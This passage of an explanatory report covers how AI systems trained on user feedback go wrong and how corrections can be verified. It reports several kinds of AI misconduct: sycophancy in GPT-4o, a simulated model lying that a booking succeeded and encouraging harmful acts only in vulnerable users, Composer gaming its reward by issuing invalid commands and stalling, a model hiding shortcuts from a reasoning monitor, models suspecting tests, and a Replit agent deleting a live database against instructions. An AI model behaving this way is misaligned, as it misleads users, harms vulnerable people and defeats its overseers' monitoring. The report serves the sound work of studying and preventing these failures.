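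The institute also noted that OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations for training by default, as it can adults', unless the teenager or a parent opts out. In one test, the supposed teenager had reported four days without sleep and was hearing voices when ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies they preferred. A psychiatrist's answer might have been useful training data, but an answer from someone in that state could easily teach the model to prefer the reply that agreed with the voices.

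## What goes wrong when a system learns from its users' reactions?

When ChatGPT asks a user to choose between two replies, the choice can become a reward signal, as can a thumbs-up, a heart, an accepted suggestion or a return visit the next day. Providers like these reactions because they cost nothing and come from the product's intended users, whereas paid raters may want different things from a chatbot. But a reaction shows only what pleased someone at that moment, and a frightened or mistaken person may be most pleased by a reply that makes their situation worse.

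Some providers use online learning to update a system from users' reactions several times a day. Others collect reactions over a longer period, train a new version partly on them, and review it before release. The over-agreeable GPT-4o update was of the second kind, so OpenAI had a chance to stop it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Confirming it would require retraining the model with each change left out in turn.

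An investigation in Khaleej Times, first published in The New York Times, describes how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers built many candidates and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then compared these in *A/B tests*, which give different versions to different groups of users. Users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily when they used it.

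The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some worried more about tone and style. Both accounts may be accurate, since the team could have discussed sycophancy without formally objecting to it. OpenAI acknowledges that it knew of the testers' doubts and launched the model anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

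The results that reassured OpenAI were weak evidence about sycophancy. Its offline evaluations looked good, but none of its launch checks measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The A/B test measured approval and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards approval. Flattery tends to improve a model's results on such a test.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

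The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was itself too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described the chatbot as a yes-man for some users throughout that spring and summer. These cases do not prove that GG caused the crises, but returning to it contained the problem without fixing it.

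OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and publish the known limitations of each update. It had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle.

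The commercial pressure behind the decision remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How a small change in weights becomes flattery

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of *w* and quality has the rest, 1 − *w*, the totals are

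honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins once the weight *w* exceeds one third. Suppose *w* is 0.30 and two teams each propose a change that would raise it by 0.02. The honest answer still wins with either change alone, which brings *w* to 0.32, but not with both, which bring it to 0.34. Testing each change separately would reveal no problem, which matches OpenAI's description of its update.

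A narrow win can still change behaviour a great deal, depending on how hard training pushes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the push. With *w* at 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the honest one 0.68. If the model originally flattered 20% of the time, a β of 10 raises this to 27%, and a β of 50 raises it to 65%. A model that never flattered would stay at zero. Training of this kind amplifies a tendency that the model already has.

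To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and picked the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. Learning from human preferences therefore doesn't always produce flattery, and a provider can check in advance where it is likely to do so.

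Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that, because raters tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the reply. Users who click a thumbs-up button are always rating replies to their own questions. The researchers did not test this conjecture, but if they are right, users' ratings are a riskier source of rewards than those of independent raters.

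They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the example above, a penalty of 0.04 would bring flattery back to the original 20%, but not below it. This requires software that can recognise agreement with a falsehood, which people often express by tone or by what they leave out. Training may also favour replies whose agreement the software fails to detect.

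### What Meta's users rewarded

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested three versions of a model on live users of its chatbot, Meta AI. All were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but they differed in the extra weight on "Love", the predicted chance that a user would attach a heart to the reply. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

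| Weight on "Love" | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million replies. That seems a small gain for a 16% drop in helpfulness, which Meta measured with a separate reward model. The 9.7% increase is also uncertain, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 19%. Han and colleagues write that they raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. However, they conclude that the version with a weight of 0.1 struck the better balance.

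Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, and the word became common. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a higher score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. When a user was in distress, a question the model didn't ask might have revealed the danger.

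Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where too much agreement can be especially harmful. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI a week or two later. But continued use can also be a sign that someone is becoming dependent on a chatbot.

### Harm to a few users, hidden in the average

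Average results from A/B tests can hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because repeatedly collecting feedback from real ones would have been very expensive and might have raised ethical problems. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on the ratings.

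In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users gave worse ratings if they heard about the error, and after a few rounds of training the model told them the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learnt to encourage them if they rewarded encouragement.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, which suggested that the 2% were easily persuaded or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' harmful wishes and advised everybody else properly. It did so even when the background did not describe the 2% as gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough to produce this behavior.

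Training rewarded the model for whatever pleased each user, and the background let it tell the groups apart without anyone instructing it to look for vulnerable people. A real chatbot can get similar information from its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

If training raised the rate of harmful replies from zero to 90% among 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only 1.8 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language do not include the cues that trigger these replies, and they showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% of such users.

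The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Mixing general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but began to deceive users more subtly, talking them out of travelling by, for instance, raising doubts about the weather in New York.

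These experiments show what can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. The users were simulated, the models were small by current standards, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. The 2% is far larger than some of the groups that matter. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it is unclear whether training would teach a model to single out so small a group. But a real chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.07% of them would supply a lot of ratings.

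### Products that learn within hours

Cursor, a company that makes an editor for programmers, uses online learning in the strict sense. Its Tab feature suggests the next change to a program, and the user can accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

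0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent unless *p* is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all the reduction was in suggestions they didn't want. This is a good result from a reward that penalises bothering people. A thumbs-up button has no such penalty built in.

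Cursor needs fresh data because its training method assumes that the ratings concern the current model. Releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the next batch of reactions takes one and a half to two hours. The cycle takes about five hours for Composer, a more capable model that edits code and runs commands, including automatic tests before each release. In one comparison on live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the share of edits that stayed in the program rose by 2.28%.

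In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learnt to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learnt to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was never penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the number of edits had begun to fall sharply, and changed the reward.

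Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will not put up with it. This is convincing for programming, where a broken command soon interrupts someone's work, but much less so for personal advice. A person whom ChatGPT has just called a genius has no reason to complain and may click the thumbs-up.

### When a system shapes its own data

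A system that learns from use also affects the data it gets next. A hospital alert does this when doctors act on it and prevent the illness it predicted. In the 2010s, predictive-policing software used records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers recorded the crimes they found, and those records went back into the software.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed mathematically how a system that learns from crime records can send every patrol to one area, even when another has almost as much crime. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and 11% in area B, and nobody records a crime unless a patrol finds it. In a simplified version of the model, patrols start evenly split, and each later round divides them in proportion to the previous round's records. After one round, B has 52.4% of the records,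 which is the correct share. But B now gets more patrols, which find more crime there, and the ratio of B's records to A's grows by 10% every round. B receives 72% of patrols after ten rounds and 99% after fifty. The paper's own model adds up records over time, so it changes more slowly, but it also ends with every patrol in B.

Their remedy is to discard some of the records from heavily patrolled areas. If 90% of patrols go to A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those found in B. With equal crime rates, the two areas then contribute equally to the data. In simulations based on data from Oakland, California, this brought patrols close to the correct split. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on patrols, also reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The remedy wastes data, and it may fail if police or residents report crime unevenly,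 as they often do.

A recent, less serious case shows that the loop can run through a model's own writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 80 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

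The reward had tended to favour replies that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI then found many of these replies in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to its programming tool. These mentions were harmless and easy to count. Flattery could spread in the same way, and would probably be harder to detect because there is no single word to search for.

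Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It requires their developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, adds that monitoring after release is key to catching risks from systems that keep learning.

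The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk area, as *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains. A hiring tool that learns from employees' later performance fits the rule well, because it has no data on how the rejected applicants would have done. The GPT-4o update fits the rule badly, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act, and it is debatable whether a model that changes only when its provider releases a new version "continues to learn". The rule also lets developers decide which measures are suitable.

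### Tay and deliberate corruption

Some users give misleading reactions on purpose. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learnt from conversations on Twitter. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, including a denial of the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Learning was only part of the problem, because Tay posted some of the worst messages when users told it to repeat their words.

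Current chatbots don't usually change their behaviour for everyone after a single conversation, but they are open to a slower version of the same attack because users rarely react to replies. Suppose a million replies receive 1,000 hearts, each from a different person. If another 200 people agree to give ten hearts each to replies that insult a certain group, they supply 2,000 of the 3,000 hearts. If the provider counts at most one heart per person, their share falls from 67% to 17%.

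Such a limit is easy to add, but attackers can open more accounts, and the provider loses information from honest people who use the product a lot. It also doesn't address the problem Williams and colleagues found, in which each vulnerable user gives a sincere rating. For those users, a provider could exclude conversations that show signs of distress from the reward. The system would then avoid learning from the worst ratings, but a habit rewarded in one kind of conversation can spread to others, as happened with the goblins.

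### Safeguards and their costs

The most basic safeguard is a gate, a set of tests that every update must pass before release. Meta's researchers found that average "Love" scores on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users across ten versions of the model. They suggest using the score to block updates that users would like less, but only alongside separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A gate that used only this score would have approved HH. A gate against flattery has to measure something that the training does not reward. Running the tests also takes time, and Cursor has to fit them into a five-hour cycle, which leaves little time for people to try the model.

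A model can slowly get worse if the provider compares each version only with the one before. A new version every five hours makes 144 in a month, so if the gate allows a drop of 0.2 points each time, the model could lose almost 29 points in a month without failing once. The provider can prevent this by also comparing every update with a fixed older model. Keeping that model running costs money, and it needs occasional replacement as people's uses change. The choice of model also matters, because a comparison with GG would have made a fairly sycophantic model look acceptable.

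Some harms appear only after weeks, so a provider also needs delayed measures of benefit. Cursor, for example, checks whether an edit is still in the program later. For personal advice, a provider might ask people a month afterwards whether they were glad they had followed it. Many won't answer, and those who were harmed may be the least likely to. By then, a fast-learning product may also have gone through 144 versions, any of which could be responsible. Usage is much easier to measure, but it can be a misleading sign of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their troubles may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but a provider that rewards its model for usage would be training it to please these people in particular.

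When the other safeguards fail, the provider needs a rollback it has already practised. OpenAI could soften GPT-4o's behaviour within hours through the system prompt, but the full rollback took a day because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Practice might shorten that, though the provider would have to keep several old versions ready for use. Even a practised provider could be tempted to keep a flawed version for its other strengths, as OpenAI did with GG. A rollback also has to cover the data, because if the provider restores the old model but keeps the ratings and replies from the faulty one, the next round of training may bring the fault back.

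## How can anyone tell whether a correction worked?

Once a provider has corrected a system, somebody has to check that the correction worked, which can mean several things. Take the pharmacy's chatbot that told a customer to stop taking a blood-pressure medicine. Success might mean that the same conversation now gets a safe answer, that similar conversations do too, that fewer customers come to harm, or that nothing else got worse. Each of these needs a different method:

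| Question | Method | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the original case fixed? | Replay the failed conversation on every new version | Whether a slightly different conversation still fails |
| Are similar cases fixed? | Run varied and simulated conversations | Whether real customers behave like the simulated ones |
| Are people harmed less? | Give the correction to some customers first, compare them with the rest, and follow up both groups | Whether it also works for groups too small to measure |
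| Did something else get worse? | Test harmless requests and unrelated abilities | Side effects that nobody thought of testing |

Most published evidence, including OpenAI's reported improvements to ChatGPT, is about what a model writes. It therefore helps answer the first two questions but is of little help with the third.

### Rerunning the failure

A *regression test* is built from a past failure and rerun on every new version to check that the failure has not returned. The pharmacy's test would contain the customer's messages, the system prompt and a rule for judging the reply. Such tests take little effort, and they catch a common problem where a later update undoes an earlier fix.

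One replay is too few to check a correction, just as it is too few to trace a cause. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single runs of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority result of 20 runs of the same prompt. The single run differed from the majority for about 7.5% of prompts, and using three runs reduced this to 5%. But a majority is a lenient standard for dangerous replies, because a chatbot that told customers to stop taking their medicine in 4 of 20 runs would still count as safe.

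It is better to decide what failure rate is tolerable and choose the number of runs to match. For example, if a correction reduced the pharmacy chatbot's harmful advice from 20% of replays to 2%, 20 replays in a row would still be clean 67% of the time.

To create similar cases, testers can vary the medicine, the customer's reason for stopping, the language and the length of the conversation. Length matters because some models miss signs of distress that come one at a time, as Peart and colleagues found with GPT-5.5. Another AI model can play the customer and react to each reply, which a fixed script cannot do. Testers also have to keep these variations, like other test cases, out of the training data.

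### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose testers run *n* independent conversations and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It makes rare failures expensive to rule out:

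| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1 |

If testers see one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The numbers also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects failures at large scale under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful replies, while the broadest also counts any failure to refuse and any gibberish.

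The rule assumes independent trials, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that a model's outputs are not always independent. Repeating a few scripts makes the dependence much worse. Suppose 1% of customers describe their situation in a way that always triggers the harmful advice. If a tester writes 100 scripts and runs each one 300 times, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 30,000 runs contains the trigger. Those runs sample only 100 customer descriptions, so the bound is 3% rather than the 0.01% that 30,000 independent trials would give.

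People can't practically read 30,000 replies, so another model usually grades them. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful replies and finds none in *n* runs, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 3/(0.8*n*), or about 1 in 8,000 for 30,000 runs. If it also wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand, people will have about 30 false alarms to check.

Even a large test with no failures may not show that the correction helped. Suppose the correction may have cut the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public benchmark, would produce no failures 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the lower one. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 4,600 runs without a failure to multiply the odds of the lower rate against the old one by ten.

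Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They trained a small model to write a safer kind of password check. The versions from before and after training typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs each, and it took a few hundred thousand runs to show that training had made failures rarer.

Their other method, which needs less computation, works out how training changed the probability of each word, then pushes the model in the opposite direction until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to estimate the real model's rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count. That is impressive for failures as rare as 1 in 100,000, but too imprecise to detect a correction that halves the rate. The method also needs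 the model's word probabilities before and after training, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. Some failures are also harder to count, because a simple program can recognise a bad password check, but recognising bad advice to a frightened person takes judgement.

### Hard tests and real rates

Testers can find failures faster by choosing difficult conversations. Suppose one in 100 conversations about medicines is difficult because the customer has side effects and keeps arguing, and suppose the corrected chatbot fails in 5% of these and never in the others. A test of 600 difficult conversations would produce about 30 failures for engineers to study. Finding 30 in ordinary conversations would take about 60,000 conversations.

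If a system fails 5% of the time on a test of difficult conversations, and these make up one in 100 real conversations and account for all its failures, its real failure rate is 0.05%. Quoting the test result as the real rate would overstate it a hundredfold. Estimating the real rate from the test therefore requires knowing how common difficult conversations are. If they made up one in 1,000 instead, the real rate would be 0.005%. A hard test is still useful for comparing two versions of a system, provided that both take the same test and that neither version's failures were used to choose its cases.

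A test can also be too hard. Kaur points out that if a method of attack succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its result doesn't help distinguish them. The success rates need to differ. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean runs if the question were again whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The pharmacy needs a test that the old chatbot usually fails and a properly corrected one usually passes.

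A random sample of real use helps to estimate how often unwanted behaviour occurs. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind safety team checks models on 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of a free Google service, as well as on purpose-built tests. AI graders looked for unwanted behaviour, but the team notes that many of the graders' flags were probably false, so someone has to check them before calculating a rate.

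### Failures without an attacker

A large set of tests can still leave out whole kinds of failure. This matters for *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 publicly reported events involving agents from 2022 to September 2026. The events include attacks, weaknesses demonstrated by researchers, and 92 failures with no attacker. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Of the 92 failures, 87 did real harm.

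Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in material that the agent reads. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of exposure: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. InjecAgent tests only attacks, so an agent with a perfect score could still delete a database without any prompting from an attacker. A company would therefore be wrong to cite the score as evidence that it had corrected a failure like Replit's. To get that evidence, it would need to give the agent a copy of the database, forbid changes, and then introduce ordinary difficulties such as a missing file or too many permissions.

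The registry is useful for choosing what to test, but it can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident and one security researcher's website is the largest single source of records. It also can't show which safeguards work, because for 390 of the 487 events the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

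### When the correction hides the problem

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn reward. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any public model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts reached the written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

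The 36.4% is a share of the shortcuts, not of all answers. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase reflects their true number, it took 126 at the end. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report an improvement of about 10%, and one who counted suspicious words would report 61%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

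For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the training process could not see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the same danger arises whenever training penalises only the violations that an imperfect monitor catches.

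The same could happen to the pharmacy. If training penalises the sentence "you can stop taking it", the chatbot may learn to write instead that many people feel better without it. A regression test that searches for the old sentence will still pass. The remedy is to judge a correction by something that training did not reward or penalise, such as a pharmacist's opinion of what a customer would do after reading the reply.

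Models may also suspect that they are being tested. OpenAI has published reasoning in which a model, told not to use code, considers whether anyone would notice and decides to obey. In another example, a model given an impossible programming task speculates about hidden tests that might run after it submits its work. If a model behaves well only because it expects a check, even thirty thousand clean runs would show little about what it does for customers. Testers can make a model less likely to suspect a test by building tests from real conversations. They can also look for the effects of suspicion by comparing failure rates in tests with those in a checked sample of actual use.

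### Are people harmed less?

Suppose 50 in every 100,000 of the pharmacy's customers stopped taking a medicine on the chatbot's advice in March. The provider corrected the chatbot in April, and the figure fell to 20 in May. The correction may explain only part of the drop. A news story may have made customers warier, or the people who asked about medicines most often may have moved to another chatbot. Companies also tend to act after an unusually bad month, and the following months would probably have been better even without a correction, an effect known as *regression to the mean*.

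Recorded harm can fall because the measurement changed, even when actual harm didn't. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful replies in the month before a correction and 100 in the month after. If the old classifier detects 90 of them and its replacement detects 60, recorded harm falls by a third. A narrower definition of "harmful" can have the same effect. A provider can avoid this by keeping a sample of conversations from before the correction and running the same classifier, with the same definition, on both periods. This doesn't correct for changes among the users, which are part of the reason Tesla's Autopilot recall is so hard to judge.

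A staged release with a comparison group deals with most of these problems. The provider gives the corrected chatbot to a random half of customers in May and to the others in June. If 40 in 100,000 customers with the old version stop a medicine on its advice during May, compared with 20 in 100,000 with the new version, the correction has halved the harm. Comparing the new version's rate with the March rate would have suggested a 60% reduction. The provider should randomly assign customers rather than conversations, because one person may ask about the same tablets five times.

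Such comparisons need many people when the harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 40 to 20 per 100,000 customers, at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 118,000 customers in each group. If the harm were ten times rarer, it would need nearly 1.2 million per group. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a pharmacy chain may not have enough customers.

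Delaying a correction for half the customers raises the same objection as withholding hospital alerts, because those customers keep a version that the provider believes is dangerous. In serious cases, the provider can first contain the harm for everyone by passing all such questions to a pharmacist, and then compare two possible corrections.

How useful the comparison groups are depends on which outcome the provider measures. OpenAI had comparison groups before it released the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, but it measured whether users liked the model. The pharmacy can use a better measure from its own records, which show whether customers collected their next packet of tablets. These records include people who gave up on the chatbot and asked another one, which the chat logs would not show. Some customers will have stopped taking the tablets on a doctor's advice, but there should be about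 as many of them in each group.

Where no such record exists, the provider must rely on a later survey, which people who were harmed may be less likely to answer. If 10% of users were harmed, and 30% of them reply compared with 60% of everyone else, the survey will show a harm rate of about 5%. This error affects both groups being compared, so it partly cancels out unless the correction also changes who replies.

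### What else got worse?

A chatbot that refused every question would pass any test for harmful advice, so the Google DeepMind team measures over-refusal as well as unsafe replies. *Steering RL Training* applies a similar standard to a small model that had learnt to cheat at programming problems by overwriting the function that checked its answers. The paper counts a remedy as successful only if the model cheats no more often than a baseline model and performs at least as well.

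A test that finds "no significant decline" may still have missed a real one. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answered 95% of harmless questions properly before the correction, and the provider tests 500 questions on each version. The uncertainty in the difference is about 2.7 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a two-point loss, which would affect 20,000 people in every million. Measuring the difference to within one point would take about 3,650 questions per version. The provider should also decide before testing how large a loss it would accept, because afterward it will be tempted to accept whatever loss it finds.

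### What companies announce

Outsiders seldom see these tests and usually see only the response that a company or a court makes public. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three public collections of AI incidents. They used a language model to extract the reported responses and could classify those in 6,893 entries. One article, for instance, reported that after disturbing videos appeared on YouTube Kids, YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and said thousands of people would be working to flag content.

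Popchanovska and colleagues counted apologies, removals and promises as responses. They recorded what news articles reported, without checking whether anyone carried out the response or whether it reduced harm. They added categories to an existing list of safety measures to cover product restrictions, legal action, financial remedies, and denial. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries, depending on the collection, contained at least one response from the added categories. This may be because journalists can see a lawsuit but usually can't see a company retraining a model.

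In a check of 100 articles, about 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to the source. Most errors left out a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, which can make a promised fix look like a completed one. Each entry would be more useful with a second article from six months later, which might show whether the company kept its promise and whether the same thing happened again.

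### Measuring the loop itself

A provider can also measure how well its correction loop works across many incidents. Five measures would cover most of it:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first harmful event until somebody recognises it | 72 days for Claude's false police tip |
| Time to contain | From detection until the harm stops or slows | Less than a day for Grok's antisemitic posts |
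| Time to correct | From detection until a lasting change reaches users | Still incomplete for Epic's sepsis model almost three years after the redesign |
| Recurrence | Repeats of the same failure per million relevant conversations, over a fixed period | Harmful advice about medicines in the six months after the correction |
| Side effects | Losses elsewhere that the correction caused | Harmless questions that the chatbot now refuses |

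Suppose a fault causes 20 harmful replies a day. The provider detects it after 30 days, contains most of it one day later, and needs another 20 days to make a lasting correction, during which two harmful replies a day still get through. The fault causes 600 harmful replies before detection, 20 more before containment, and 40 more before the lasting correction. Halving the time to detection would prevent 300 of them, while halving the time from containment to correction would prevent 20. A company that reports only how quickly it fixed a problem after hearing about it may therefore leave out the period when most of the harm occurred.

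Detection times, however, exist only for incidents that somebody has detected. If a company has found ten incidents after two days each, its average is two days. If it then improves its searches and finds five incidents from 200 days ago, the average rises to 68 days, and the company looks worse because it searched better. Grouping incidents by the date they happened shows that the increase comes from older incidents, but it doesn't reveal those that are still undetected.

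Staff can run a drill to estimate what share of harmful conversations human monitors catch, and how quickly, by planting artificial ones among the real conversations without telling the monitors. Google DeepMind (2026) already tracks similar figures for its monitoring of agents: the share of traffic it covers, the share of bad behaviour it catches, and the time to respond. Staff can plant only the kinds of harm they have thought of, so drills should include some conversations based on complaints that the monitors originally missed, such as Allan Brooks's.

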